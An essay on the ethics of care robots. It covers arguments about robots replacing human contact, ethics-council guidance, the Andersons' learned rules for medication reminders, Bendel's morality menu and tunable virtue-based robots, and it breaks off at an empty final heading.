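The Sharkeys object to calling lifting, carrying and cleaning "dull and dirty" work that robots should take over, since carers and patients talk and come to trust each other during these tasks. Austria's Bioethics Commission, in *Robots in the Care of Older People* (2018), discusses the Sharkeys' example of automated spoon-feeding, which saves time and lets someone eat without help but also removes a conversation from each meal. Robert and Linda Sparrow deny that a robot can give genuine care at all, because care requires recognising someone as an individual and wanting to understand and meet her needs. Parviainen and Pirhonen, in *Vulnerable Bodies in Human–Robot Interactions*, reach a similar view by considering touch. They argue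 that a robot can take care of a patient but cannot care about her.

The Sparrows are probably right about what robots lack. But the Bioethics Commission asks why anyone should expect more from a robot than competent care, which is a fair reply for a single lift. The reply is much weaker if machines competently lift, feed and wash someone for a whole week and that person sees nobody. The person has lost human contact, though no single robot took it away. Evaluating each practice separately, as van Wynsberghe does, could therefore lead to approving every robot while missing their combined effect.

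Without a robot, though, many people have to wait for help. The Bioethics Commission describes a robot wheelchair that would take its user to the toilet whenever she wanted, so she would not have to ask for help and wait for a suitable moment. Robots might also let people stay longer in their own homes, which most older people want. But in a project with older women that the Commission cites, the participants cared more about interdependence than independence, and wanted to contribute something to their relationships with carers.

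A second objection is that robots treat people as things. In Eindhoven University of Technology's *The dilemmas of a care robot in the home*, the ethicist Lambèr Royakkers warns that patients may start to feel like objects when robots feed and lift them. His remedy is to have the robot ask the patient for help now and then. This could be good for someone who can shift her own weight during a lift, but it would be patronising if the robot asked for help it didn't need.

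Human carers also treat people as objects. The Bioethics Commission repeats an account, quoted by the Sharkeys, of a hospital patient who had been asking for a urine bottle for an hour and a half. When his wife complained, the nurse told her not to worry, because the staff would have changed the sheets. Van Wynsberghe's doctoral thesis, *Designing robots with care*, likewise lists abuse by carers and people's need for care at all hours among the reasons for considering robots. A robot would have brought the patient his bottle, but so would a second nurse, and the Commission asks why a technical solution should take priority over fixing the staffing.

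Some patients find it embarrassing to have another person handle them. According to the German Ethics Council, some people want a carer present even while they wash, whereas others find this deeply disturbing and would find a machine a relief. Surveys suggest that the second group may be a minority. In a representative German survey about an imaginary, fully developed robot, three quarters of respondents approved of it reminding people to take medicine, eat or drink, and 65 per cent approved of it helping someone up after a fall, but only half approved of it helping people use the toilet. The respondents were members of the general public, and people who need that help every day might answer differently.

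A robot that spares a patient's modesty may reduce her privacy in another way. It needs sensors, such as a camera, to find her body and judge how she is moving, and it may send the data elsewhere. The Bioethics Commission distinguishes control over information, physical privacy, freedom from unwanted reminders, and freedom from interference in decisions. The Sharkeys' worry about control concerns the last of these. They imagine a robot that switches off a forgotten hotplate or stops someone climbing on a shaky chair, and then one that prevents her from pouring a third glass of wine. The Commission judges such restrictions by whether she agreed to them and can change them.

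### Do robots give staff more time?

The reply that robots relieve staff is partly a claim that they save time, and the evidence for this is thin. In 2018 the Bioethics Commission called the promised savings unproven and pointed out that developers mostly tested robots in laboratories. Its best evidence is a 2008 study in which Bilge Mutlu and Jodi Forlizzi observed a robot that carried food, linen and samples around a hospital. On wards where patients needed a lot of attention, staff found the robot a nuisance because it arrived when they could not interrupt their work and collided with people in a hurry. One manager said that the robot had saved the hospital from paying people to collect carts and linen, but that her own staff had to take on the remaining work without extra people.

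Her complaint shows why a hospital's total wage bill is a poor measure, because a robot can save money for one department and take time from another. A lifting robot might add similar hidden work, since somebody has to charge it, clean it, fetch it and deal with its faults. A suit such as HAL also needs a nurse for every lift, so it mainly protects the nurse's back. That could still help staffing a lot if fewer nurses left through injury, but the benefit would appear over years rather than within a single shift.

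Even if a robot does save staff time, that time may not go to patients. The German Ethics Council describes how, if a robot helps someone get up, dress or eat, helpers could see that person less often and be given extra duties elsewhere. Relatives could also visit less often if a monitoring robot makes them feel that fewer visits are necessary.

Recent studies of robots have often asked for people's opinions, which leaves this question open. *The Promises and Challenges for Ethical Carebots*, by Respess, Blalock, Lobaton and colleagues, describes a pilot with a humanoid Pepper robot, eleven older adults and nine family carers. Nearly everyone interviewed thought such robots could be valuable companions for people who are lonely, although many worried about patronising language. The team also notes the concern that robots could separate older people from human contact. Interviews after a short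 trial cannot show whether that happens. To find out, researchers would have to record how long staff and relatives spend with each person before a robot arrives and again several months afterwards.

### Two national ethics councils

Both councils want robots to supplement human carers, but under the blunter Austrian rule, developers should design robots only as "tandems" that involve a human caregiver. HAL is literally a tandem, but a robot that lifts someone who is home alone is not, unless a carer watching remotely counts. The rule is in tension with the Commission's own praise for machines that make older people less dependent on the presence of carers. Van Wynsberghe's suggestion about RI-MAN in the home is more permissive.

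The German Ethics Council judges each use of a robot by its effect on the person's well-being, self-determination, identity, relationships, privacy, intimacy and modesty, rather than setting such a design rule. A robot must promote the person's well-being or at least not damage it. These criteria could conflict, for instance if a robot that protects a woman's modesty leaves her lonelier, and the council does not rank them. Instead, it says the carer and the person receiving care should decide together, and the person receiving care should make the final decision. If she cannot consent, relatives, nurses and doctors should work out what she would have wanted.

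This decision at the bedside is the first of three levels of responsibility. Care homes and manufacturers form the second level and must train staff, maintain the robots and take nurses' practical experience into account. Politicians and insurers form the third, and they decide who can afford a robot. The council says paying for robots must not take money from other parts of care. It also wants care guidelines to state which parts of an activity a machine may take over, completely or partly, and which should stay free of robots. That would turn some of van Wynsberghe's case-by-case judgements into fixed constraints.

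Both councils protect the right to refuse. The Austrian commission wants users to be able to tell a robot that they do not accept its help. It also wants users and carers to be able to reconfigure robots easily as needs change, which it describes as a largely unsolved technical problem. The German council adds that a care home should explain its technology to people before they move in, including the alternatives and what happens if they refuse. This advance explanation is the more useful protection because, as the Austrian commission observes, refusing is easier in a private household than in an institution that already relies on robots. A resident who learns about the lifting robot only after moving in has a right to refuse it but may have nowhere else to go.

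### Inside a robotics company

Van Wynsberghe published her method for engineers as well as ethicists. *From care practices to speculative vignettes* calls the work widely acclaimed but identifies no empirical study that had followed the method. Landuyt (2026), in *From Moral Will to Moral Skill*, a thesis at Delft University of Technology, tried to apply it at Heemskerk Innovative Technology, a small Dutch robotics firm that was working with Tiago, a wheeled robot with arms. He studied only how Tiago drives through corridors where patients and staff are walking, so his results concern a robot that keeps its distance from people and apply only indirectly to lifting.

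He reports interviews with 19 engineers and caregivers, including four long interviews with the firm's engineers. On the care side, he observed interviews that project partners conducted and questioned nurses and movement therapists himself while the robot was in use.

The first obstacle was that engineers and care staff used the same words for different things. The engineers took reciprocity to mean that the robot acknowledged an input, for example with a flashing light, while the care staff took it to mean a relationship in which each side adapts to the other. Landuyt responded with what he calls a prospective value hierarchy, a chart that breaks down a care value into requirements an engineer can meet.

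The second obstacle was that the method itself has no step for the months of programming, when engineers make many of the ethical choices. Landuyt sets the method out in six steps, which go straight from describing the robot to evaluating the practice with the robot in it. One engineer told him that a patient's experience is hard to take into account because nobody can measure it the way they measure the weight a robot lifts. The project leader admitted that the team left such checks until the last moment.

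The navigation software shows what these choices look like. Twenty times a second, it generates 250 possible paths for the next three seconds and gives each one a cost:

J = w_goal × C_goal + w_safe × C_obs + w_social × C_momentum

The first term penalises paths that make poor progress towards the destination, and the second penalises those that come too near obstacles. The third penalises changing sides while passing someone. If the robot has begun to pass a patient on her left, switching to the right sharply raises the penalty, so it tends to keep to a course she can predict. The three weights, written *w*, determine how much each term counts. Raising the social weight makes the robot more considerate and perhaps slower. Leaving it at zero is also an ethical decision, though the engineer probably makes it without noticing. Landuyt therefore added a development phase in which the team records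 such trade-offs, and turned the six steps into a repeating cycle. The engineers said that his tools helped them organise what they had been doing by instinct, which is encouraging, though it is the opinion of one small team.

The third obstacle appeared when Landuyt asked 20 people, including patients, carers and managers, to compare an efficient style of driving with a more socially aware one. Their judgements depended on the place, so driving that seemed safe in a hospital seemed rude in a care home. This supports van Wynsberghe's decision to begin with context, and means a manufacturer cannot choose one set of weights for every building. Each hospital or care home would have to adjust the weights, within limits on speed and distance that the manufacturer sets. Individual patients could hardly do so in a corridor, where the robot passes many people in a minute. But a lifting robot holds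 one person at a time, so it could follow that person's wishes about how fast to lift and whether to pause halfway.

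## A robot that reminds patients to take medicine: values fixed by experts

A lifting robot can let a patient choose how fast it lifts her because the choice hardly affects her health, but refusing a prescribed drug can harm her. If she refuses, a robot can leave her alone, remind her again later or tell the doctor, and someone has to decide in advance when it should do each. Michael Anderson, a computer scientist at the University of Hartford, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher at the University of Connecticut, wanted ethicists to make that decision. In the 2000s they wrote programs that derived a general rule from ethicists' answers about particular patients, and they then put such a rule into Nao, a small humanoid robot. In their 2010 *Scientific American* article "Robot Be Good", they said they believed it was the first robot to choose its actions by an ethical principle.

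### Ross's duties

The Andersons' first program, Jeremy, applied Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism, which holds that the right action is the one that produces the most net pleasure. For each action, a user entered how pleasant or unpleasant it would be for each person, from +2 to −2, and how likely that was (0.8, 0.5 or 0.2). The program multiplied the two numbers for each person, added up the results and recommended the action with the highest total. In *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006) note that most ethicists reject utilitarianism because it could permit killing one person to save five.

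They turned instead to the British philosopher W. D. Ross, who proposed in 1930 that people have seven duties: to keep their promises, make amends for wrongs, return favours, treat others as they deserve, do good, avoid causing harm and improve themselves. Ross called these prima facie duties, meaning that each counts in favour of an action but can be outweighed by another. For example, someone should break a trivial promise if doing so would prevent serious harm.

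Ross relied on intuition to decide between conflicting duties. The Andersons argued in *How Machines Can Advance Ethics* (Philosophy Now) that this left too much room for excuses, since people tend to stress whichever duty suits their own interests. They wanted a rule for deciding which duty takes priority in which circumstances.

The Andersons turned to medicine, where they thought ethicists agreed more than elsewhere. Tom Beauchamp and James Childress had already narrowed the principles for doctors and nurses to four: respect for autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good and justice. The Andersons' advice program, MedEthEx, used all of these except justice. It dealt only with whether a health-care worker should accept a competent adult's refusal of treatment or try once more to change the patient's mind, and forcing the treatment was never an option.

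### Scoring a refused antibiotic

MedEthEx scores each of the two actions on how well it satisfies each duty. A score of +2 means that the action satisfies the duty as far as possible, −2 means that it seriously violates the duty, and 0 means that the duty is not involved. For autonomy, trying again scores −1 because it puts some pressure on the patient. Accepting the refusal scores +2 if the decision is fully autonomous and +1 if it isn't. A decision is fully autonomous if the patient makes it with enough understanding and without outside pressures, such as a lack of money, or inner ones, such as pain, the effects of drugs or irrational fear.

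Suppose a patient refuses an antibiotic because of long-held religious beliefs. In *Machine Ethics in Care*, the philosopher Catrin Misselhorn considers a version in which the infection is not too serious and the patient understands the risk. Accepting the refusal scores +2 for autonomy, −1 for avoiding harm and −1 for doing good. Trying to persuade the patient scores −1, +1 and +1 on the same duties. If the program simply added up the scores, it would try to persuade the patient, since that totals 1 and accepting totals 0. But the ethicists the Andersons relied on would accept the refusal, even in the original version, where the patient will probably die. The program therefore needs another way of weighing the duties.

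The Andersons trained it on four cases. They took the right answers from a book on medical decisions by Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock and from the ethicist on their own team. The scores below are for autonomy, avoiding harm and doing good, in that order.

| What the patient refuses, and why | Accept | Try again | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| An antibiotic for a deadly infection, on religious grounds | +2, −2, −2 | −1, +2, +2 | Accept |
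| A drug that only eases the symptoms of a virus, because of false rumours about its safety | +1, 0, −1 | −1, 0, +1 | Accept |
| Chemotherapy that would add a few months of life, because he has convinced himself he has no cancer | +1, −1, −1 | −1, +1, +1 | Try again |
| Safe surgery to remove a large growth on his face, because he is depressed and resigned to being an outcast | +1, 0, −2 | −1, 0, +2 | Try again |

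The chemotherapy case and Misselhorn's antibiotic case have the same scores except for a one-point difference in autonomy, which reverses the answer. The autonomy scores differ because the cancer patient, unlike the religious patient, is deceiving himself.

Giving each duty a fixed weight (*a* for autonomy, *h* for avoiding harm and *g* for doing good) would not work either. In the deadly infection case, accepting the refusal gains 3 points on autonomy and loses 4 on each of the other duties, so it is right only if 3*a* > 4*h* + 4*g*. In the chemotherapy case, trying again gains 2 points on each of the other duties and loses 2 on autonomy, so it is right only if *h* + *g* > *a*, which means 4*h* + 4*g* > 4*a*. Both answers can be right only if 3*a* > 4*a*, which is impossible for a positive weight. But this depends on the scale. If a fully autonomous refusal scored +10 instead of +2, fixed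 weights could reproduce all the ethicists' answers.

### A rule from four cases

The Andersons used inductive logic programming, a method that searches for logical conditions that fit a set of examples. They gave the program the four cases and four mirror images, in which the wrong action appeared as the better one. It looked for conditions that held in every correct case and in none of the mirror images. The result compares two actions by subtracting the second one's scores from the first one's. The first action is better if any of these holds:

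- its advantage on autonomy is at least 3;
- it is behind by no more than 1 on autonomy, 1 on avoiding harm and 3 on doing good;
- it is ahead by at least 1 on avoiding harm and behind by no more than 2 on autonomy;
- it is ahead by at least 3 on doing good and behind by no more than 2 on autonomy.

In Misselhorn's antibiotic case, accepting the patient's refusal scores 3 points higher on autonomy than challenging it, so the top condition holds and the program recommends accepting. Anderson and colleagues' full rule is that a health-care worker should challenge a refusal if it "isn't fully autonomous" and accepting it would either violate, to any degree, the duty to avoid harm or severely violate the duty to do good.

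With three duties and these scores, the dilemma has 18 possible profiles. The rule gave the right answer in the 14 that were not among the program's examples, but this was an easier test than it sounds. If it is right to accept a fully autonomous refusal that will kill the patient, it must also be right to accept one with less at stake, which settles eight of the 14. Similar comparisons settle four more. The program had to go beyond its examples only in the other two, where a less than fully autonomous refusal would cause harm but not deprive the patient of any other benefit.

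Still, the rule is short enough for a doctor to read and dispute, and the Andersons thought nobody had stated it before. Later summaries changed it in ways that matter. The version in Scientific American leaves out the condition that the refusal isn't fully autonomous. In Misselhorn's summary, caregivers "override" the patient, which is a much greater power than asking again.

### When the robot reminds and when it reports

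The Andersons also applied the method to EthEl ("ethical eldercare"), a system that reminds people to take their medicine. They then programmed the principle into Nao, a robot 58 centimetres tall that could walk to a patient, bring the medicine, talk, and email an overseer, usually a doctor.

A reminder robot has to decide repeatedly what to do, because a missed dose that hardly matters at ten o'clock may matter a lot by two. The doctor enters five things beforehand: when the patient should take the medicine, the greatest harm that could follow from missing it, how long that harm would take to occur, the greatest benefit of taking it, and how long before that benefit is lost. The robot uses these to calculate how far each available action currently satisfies or violates the three duties, and it recalculates as time passes.

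In *Toward ethical intelligent autonomous healthcare agents*, Anderson and Anderson imagine a day in an assisted-living home with a fuller version of EthEl. One resident takes a medicine that keeps him comfortable. The robot does other jobs until the dose is due, then finds him and reminds him, because a reminder would do him good. He is talking to someone and says he will take the medicine later. A short delay would do him little harm, so the robot puts respect for his autonomy first and leaves.

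The robot comes back later because the doctor has indicated that the patient will soon be in a lot of pain. This time the patient ignores it. Another postponement would violate the duty to avoid harm. The robot explains this to him, and when he still doesn't respond, it finds a nurse and tells her.

A simple alarm would remind the patient on schedule, and a stricter one might call the doctor after every third refusal. Misselhorn points out that EthEl has the advantage of tying reminders and reports to what is at stake, so it interrupts neither too often nor too rarely. But the doctor enters all five numbers, and much of the ethical judgement lies in choosing them. A man who would rather be in pain than drowsy while his daughter visits can put the robot off for a while, but he cannot tell it that the pain matters less to him than the doctor assumed.

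### The later rule and a missing condition

The Andersons later developed a rule specifically for whether to notify the overseer. It again compares scores, this time for notifying minus not notifying. The robot should notify if any of these holds:

- notifying is ahead by at least 1 on preventing harm;
- it is ahead by at least 3 on benefit;
- it is behind by no more than 1 on harm, 3 on benefit and 1 on autonomy.

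A patient might refuse a pill that would make her slightly more comfortable but that she can skip without harm. Notifying the doctor scores 0 for harm, +1 for benefit and −1 for autonomy, while staying silent scores 0, −1 and +1. The differences are 0, 2 and −2. Notifying has no advantage on harm, too small an advantage on benefit and too large a disadvantage on autonomy, so the robot stays silent. If missing the pill would harm her, notifying would score +1 for harm and silence −1. That difference of 2 meets the top condition, so the robot notifies the doctor.

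Unlike MedEthEx, this rule does not take into account how well the patient has thought about a refusal. Any preventable harm is enough for a report, so the robot would report the refusal of the religious man whose decision MedEthEx would have accepted as final. There are reasons for the change, since a robot can hardly judge whether a refusal is fully autonomous, and a report leaves the decision to a person who can. But protection for a well-considered refusal now depends on how the doctor responds, and a patient who refuses the same drug every day could face the same conversation every day.

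Hooker and Kim (2018), in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, deny that a report violates a patient's autonomy, because they think an action does so only if it interferes with something the person plans to do. A preference that the doctor not find out doesn't count as a plan. If the institution withdraws privileges from people who miss their medicine, a report could interfere with a patient's plans, and the robot should send one only if she gave informed consent to this arrangement and had a realistic alternative to consenting.

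Advance consent is a good idea, and the Andersons' rule doesn't allow for it. But the definition of autonomy is too narrow. If a woman tells nobody about her illness and a machine reports her, she has lost control over something important, even if the report doesn't stop her from doing anything.

### Do ethicists know better?

Ross treated the moral convictions of "thoughtful and well-educated people" as the data of ethics. The Andersons narrowed this group to professional ethicists. *A Softwaremodule for an Ethical Elder Care Robot* (Misselhorn, 2019) identifies this change as the first weakness of their approach. In a 2011 chapter that Hooker and Kim quote, the Andersons defended it by appealing to "an expertise that comes from thinking long and deeply about ethical matters". They doubted that ordinary people were the best judges of ethical dilemmas.

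Hooker and Kim reply that moral intuitions shift with irrelevant details of a situation and that professionals' intuitions seem no more reliable than anyone else's. They admit that their evidence for the second claim is indirect. The review they cite compares how ethicists behave with what they believe, so it doesn't test ethicists' judgements about patients.

Misselhorn's objection would hold even if ethicists reasoned better. She draws on the American philosopher John Rawls, who gave six reasons why careful, rational people keep disagreeing about moral questions. The evidence is often complex and conflicting. People who agree on what is relevant may still weigh it differently, and moral concepts are vague enough to need interpretation. How someone weighs evidence and values depends on the whole course of their life. Moral considerations on different sides of a question may be incompatible,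 and some values can be realised only at the expense of others. Rawls concluded that reasonable people will hold different views, not that nothing is right or wrong. Misselhorn infers that each of them has a right to make their own moral decisions. She thinks this right has special weight in care, where the decision mainly affects the person being cared for, so she calls it paternalism when a group of experts decides alone.

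The Andersons reply that people are more likely to agree about how machines should treat us than about how we should treat each other, and that the cases on which everyone agrees attract less discussion than the difficult ones. Where ethicists do disagree, they say, machines should not decide. Hooker and Kim answer that a machine sometimes can't avoid deciding, because doing nothing is also a choice. A reminder robot that stays silent because ethicists are divided in effect follows the view of those who favour silence. The Andersons recommend keeping such robots out of any area where ethicists disagree, but then the patient also goes without the reminders that nobody objects to.

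In *GenEth*, Anderson and Anderson (2014) also compared the program's answers with those of five ethicists on 28 questions about medication reminders, refused treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. The ethicists agreed with the program in 123 of 140 answers, or about 88 per cent, and a majority agreed with it on every question. One of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed every time. Without her answers, the figure is 95 of 112, or about 85 per cent. The program had also trained on 60 per cent of the questions, so the test measures how far other ethicists share the views of those who trained it more than how well it handles new cases. The ethicists disagreed most about refused treatment, the dilemma MedEthEx was built for.

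Agreement among five ethicists does not establish that a patient should accept their answer. As Moor said of robots, being competent to make a decision does not give them the authority to make it, and the same is true of ethicists. Ethicists can be very useful for finding considerations that others miss and for spotting contradictions. The Andersons' original rule gives the patient the last word when a refusal is fully autonomous. The dispute is mainly about the other cases, where somebody has to decide how much harm justifies another reminder or a call to the nurse. Patients could answer many of these questions themselves in advance.

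The program could use a patient's own answers as the examples it learns from, but the Andersons think the right examples come from experts. More recently, they have also tried to give public opinion some weight, using crowdsourced data. Misselhorn objects that this only adds the majority's view to the experts' and doesn't help a patient who disagrees with both. She instead proposes a robot that learns what its user values.

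### More duties and other tasks

Three duties are probably enough for a robot to decide whether to remind a patient again, but they are too few for much else that happens in a care home. Misselhorn wants a robot to distinguish physical health from mental well-being, and to consider dignity, privacy, social contact and enjoyment. She doubts that all of these fit under the three duties, or that a program can weigh them against each other on one scale.

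In Scientific American, the Andersons give an example of an ordinary conflict that requires a duty of fairness, which MedEthEx left out. Two residents want the television remote at the same time to watch different programmes. The robot gives it to the one who missed her programme the day before and explains that this is fair. Respect for autonomy can't settle the matter, because both women have made autonomous choices.

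Scores also become harder to defend when many people are involved. Hooker and Kim imagine a company that has an innocent manager jailed to raise its share price. If ten thousand shareholders each gain one point, the violation of her autonomy must score below −10,000 to prevent this, but with a single shareholder −2 would be enough. They see no reason why the value of her autonomy should depend on how many people profit from violating it. A robot that divides its time between thirty residents may face this problem, though one that serves a single patient does not.

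GenEth, the program that produced the later rule, was designed partly to address the worry about too few duties. It starts with no duties. An ethicist describes a case, says which action is right and names the features that make it so, and the program infers a duty to increase or reduce each feature. If two cases have identical scores but opposite answers, it reports a contradiction. The ethicist must then name a feature that distinguishes the cases or use a wider range of scores.

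The Andersons applied GenEth to a car that can take control from its driver. If the driver leaves his lane to avoid an object, the car should not intervene, but if he keeps drifting across an empty road, it should take over. Speeding also justifies taking over, unless he is rushing a passenger to hospital. GenEth used six such cases to produce a rule with five features, including staying in lane and preventing collisions. The rule learned for medicine would be useless here. Only the procedure carries over to another task, and each new task needs its own cases and agreement about the answers.

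*A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2019) extended the approach to a robot with a wider range of jobs, in a simulation and on a physical machine. An earlier poster, *Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems*, explains that the robot sorts all its possible actions by ethical preference and carries out the top one. It can charge its battery, remind, warn or engage with a patient, notify someone, or look for a task. It has seven duties, including keeping commitments, staying ready for work and preventing the patient from sitting or lying still for too long. Warning a patient counts as a violation of autonomy, and notifying someone else counts as a worse one.

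This addresses the complaint that the earlier robot could do only one thing, but not Misselhorn's complaint about rigidity, because two patients in the same situation still get the same treatment even if they care about different things. The seven duties also don't include privacy or dignity.

### What later work kept

Parts of this approach have lasted, though few researchers would now build a care robot around a rule learned from four cases. METHAD, an advice program from the Technical University of Munich, also tries to make medical ethics computable. In *Building an Algorithmic Advisory System for Moral Decision Making*, Meier and Hein (2023) present it as the first algorithm to advise on a range of dilemmas in medical institutions, whereas MedEthEx covered only one. METHAD replaces logical conditions with fuzzy cognitive maps, networks in which each factor strengthens or weakens others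 by degrees. Like MedEthEx, it gives advice and leaves the decision to the staff.

In *Case-Based Robotic Architecture with Multiple Underlying Ethical Frameworks for Human-Robot Interaction*, Chen, Arkin and colleagues also use examples of right and wrong conduct to guide a robot. They take the examples from several ethical frameworks because there is no agreement on which moral theory is correct. The Andersons assumed more agreement, since they expected ethicists to converge on one answer wherever a robot was fit to act.

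The Andersons' robots can justify what they do, and this is the feature most worth keeping. Each condition in a rule comes from particular cases, so a nurse who wonders why the robot called her could look up the condition that applied and the patients, real or invented, behind it. She could then object that this patient is different, but the robot could not use her objection until somebody retrained it.

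## The morality menu: sliders that let users set a robot's conduct

The Andersons let ethicists choose their robots' values. In 2018 Oliver Bendel, who works on machine ethics at FHNW, a Swiss university of applied sciences, proposed letting users choose instead. His "morality menu" lists rules of conduct on a screen, each with a slider that switches it on or off. The machine should then behave as the user would. *The Morality Menu as a Model for Siri?* (2026) explains that Bendel calls this a proxy morality because the machine carries out moral rules that humans have defined and has no consciousness or responsibility of its own.

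### A vacuum cleaner that stops for ladybirds

The idea grew out of an earlier project, *LADYBIRD* (Bendel, 2017), which designed a robot vacuum cleaner that spares harmless and useful insects. An ordinary one sucks up spiders and beetles with the dirt. When the robot finds something in its path, it checks whether the thing is an animal and, if so, how big it is. A cat needs no protection because it is too large to suck up. For a ladybird, the robot stops and alerts anyone at home, who can then carry the insect outside. It recognises ladybirds using a colour sensor, a program that measures the spots and a final check of the whole shape, since other things, such as a piece of pizza, can also be red with spots.

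Bendel wrote reasons beside the branches of this decision tree, some moral and others about cost or safe operation, and suggested printing these reasons in the manual. In 2017 three students used ready-made modules to build a small robot that paused its work when it recognised ladybirds or objects like them. Bendel describes the robot in *Das LADYBIRD-Projekt* (2019) and mentions a woman at a public event who objected that ladybirds were little monsters overrunning the world.

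Her objection is the reason for a menu, since some people fetch the vacuum cleaner because they have seen a spider. Bendel first thought shops could sell different models or adapt the robot for each buyer. A menu is cheaper, and the owner can change the settings later.

### From a chatbot to a care robot

Bendel sketched two menus in 2018, one for LADYBIRD and one for voice assistants such as Google Duplex, which calls businesses to make bookings for its owner. The voice assistant menu had a slider for choosing between a humanlike and a machine-like voice.

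Three other students built the first working version between June 2019 and January 2020. It controlled a chatbot, MOBO, rather than a robot. The user entered some personal details and then switched nine rules on or off. According to *The CARE-MOMO Project* (2022), the settings included whether MOBO complimented the user, threatened the user or showed prejudice in its replies. The user could also choose whether MOBO addressed them formally or informally, a choice German speakers have to make whenever they say "you".

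In 2020 Simon Giller, another FHNW student, proposed a standard file format for moral rules, so that people could write their rules once and transfer them to different machines. He left defining a shared vocabulary to later work. That is probably harder, since a rule such as "spare small animals" has no effect in a machine that cannot recognise small animals.

Marc Heimann adapted the menu in 2022 for Lio, a care robot made by the Swiss company F&P Robotics. Lio could already move about, sense its surroundings and talk, but patients could not adjust its conduct to their moral and social ideas. With the prototype, they use sliders on a display to set how the robot treats them. The company could adopt all or part of the module and improve it after trying it in care homes. *The CARE-MOMO in Florence* (2022) says that the menu supports patients' autonomy and ensures their well-being. The design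 alone makes the claim about autonomy plausible, but the claim about well-being needs a trial with patients, because people sometimes choose things that do them no good.

Commercial products have begun to offer milder versions of such settings. In the summer of 2026, Apple's voice assistant Siri gained sliders for speaking pace and expressivity, which partly determine how human it sounds.

### Manners, preferences and moral matters

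A menu gives every setting the same kind of slider, so a choice about politeness looks much like a choice about cruelty. But the settings differ in whom they affect and whether they could wrong anyone.

| Setting | Machine | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Formal or informal address | MOBO | Manners |
| Compliments | MOBO | Manners |
| Speaking pace and expressivity | Siri | Preference |
| Humanlike or machine-like voice | Voice assistant | Preference or moral matter |
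| Sparing insects | LADYBIRD | Moral matter |
| Prejudiced replies | MOBO | Moral matter |
| Threats | MOBO | Moral matter |

Some settings are matters of taste or manners in one situation and moral questions in another. Compliments are usually just good manners, but they raise a moral question when a robot uses them to talk a lonely patient into something. A humanlike voice is a preference when only the owner hears it, but when the assistant phones a restaurant, the person who answers may believe she is talking to a human being, and she had no say in the setting. A passenger who chooses the rule a car follows in a crash also affects people who had no say, with much higher stakes.

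Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has limited what users can decide about a robot's voice. It requires providers to design systems that deal directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Bendel's chatbot GOODBOT, from 2013, kept reminding users that it was only a machine, and in 2017 he suggested to a European Parliament working group that a care robot might do the same. A menu can still let the owner choose a pleasant human voice for phone calls, but it can't let him conceal that the speaker is an AI.

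### Bendel's case for the menu

Bendel argues that moral machines don't need a global ethics in many situations at home and in the garden, because only the morality of the residents and owners counts there. This is his reply to critics, who often say that such machines must fail because people don't share one. The vacuum cleaner does what its owner would have done, and people who care about insects can buy a feature that protects them, as they buy fair-trade coffee. He sees no serious problem with people handing over this responsibility. He also likes that the menu can make machines seem less human. Someone who chooses a machine-like voice, or regular reminders that the machine is artificial, may be less likely to believe it has feelings.

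Bendel admits that a LADYBIRD that makes an exception for spiders contradicts its own purpose. In *The morality menu project* (2020), he concludes that the menu could be a valuable addition to certain moral machines. He regards self-driving cars and autonomous weapons as far more difficult cases.

His argument about the home works well for forms of address but less well where several people share the home. One of them may want spiders removed and another may want them left alone, and the menu gives them no way to settle this. The argument is also odd when applied to insects, because Bendel began from the common view that people shouldn't kill harmless animals. The beetle's life matters whatever the owner has selected, unless that view is wrong, in which case LADYBIRD is a preference like any other.

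### Tuning a robot's character

In *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants*, Ramanayake and Nallur (2024) replace the list of rules with a few character traits. They draw on virtue ethics, a tradition associated with Aristotle, which judges conduct by the character behind it and holds that people learn to act well from good examples. Their robot has three adjustable traits: how much it values a resident's autonomy, how much it values her well-being, and how much risk it will accept. They hope this will take less work than writing new rules for every place where a robot operates. One proposal they cite would need nearly 200 rules to adapt a self-driving car to a single region.

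They tested the traits in a computer simulation of assisted living, with one robot and one resident, using a version of the Andersons' refused-medicine dilemma. The robot reminds the resident to take her medicine. She puts it off once, then acknowledges the reminder but doesn't take the medicine. The robot can remind her again, alert a care worker immediately, or record the missed dose in a log that the care worker reviews several times a week. Its built-in rule is to alert the care worker.

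The robot also has a store of cases in which an experienced care practitioner judged what was acceptable, and it consults the three most similar ones. It may break its rule only if those cases support doing so and the action fits its character. Character also matters when the practitioner's cases advise against something that the rules allow. Alerting the care worker, for example, scores −0.7 for autonomy. If the cases count against an alert because it intrudes too much, the robot rules it out when that score is lower than

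(C − 10) / 10

where C is the strength of its autonomy trait, up to 10. At C = 8 the limit is −0.2, so the robot will not send the alert. At C = 2 the limit is −0.8, and the alert remains possible.

Ramanayake and Nallur tested four robot characters in six cases in which a resident did not take her medicine. The cases differed in how important the medicine was and how many doses she had already missed. The robot's traits made the most difference when the medicine was something like a painkiller.

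| Character | No earlier doses missed | Two earlier doses missed |
|---|---|---|
| High autonomy, very low risk | Keeps reminding her | Keeps reminding her |
| High autonomy, high risk | Follows up twice, then records it | Follows up once, then records it |
| Moderate on all three traits | Follows up twice, then records it | Keeps reminding her |
| High well-being, high risk | Follows up, then alerts the care worker | Alerts the care worker at once |

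When the medicine was for blood pressure and the resident had not missed any earlier doses, the well-being robot alerted the care worker at once, while the other three followed up first. In the other cases, where the medicine was insulin or the resident had already missed two doses of blood-pressure medicine, all four robots alerted the care worker the first time she failed to do as she had said.

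Two ethicists rated every robot in every case from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 5 (highly acceptable). Only one of the 48 ratings was below 3, a 2 for the moderate robot that kept pestering the resident about a painkiller. The ethicist who gave it also objected that the two autonomy robots should have acted in character in the blood-pressure case, even against the expert's opinion. The ratings are less impressive than they look, because Ramanayake and Nallur asked the ethicists to take each robot's character, rules and expert cases into account. A robot could therefore earn a good rating partly for following its settings, whether or not they were good.

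The ethicist's second objection is that tuning loses some of its purpose if expert opinion can always block a departure from the rules, because a resident's wishes then count only where the expert doesn't feel strongly. Ramanayake and Nallur built in this caution to stop a strong trait from pushing the robot to extremes, and it is surely right for insulin. But they consulted only one practitioner for the store of cases, so one person's judgements set the limits for everybody. They also expect care homes to choose the robot's character, whereas the Lio menu lets the patient set the sliders.

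### Harmful settings and how easily help turns into harm

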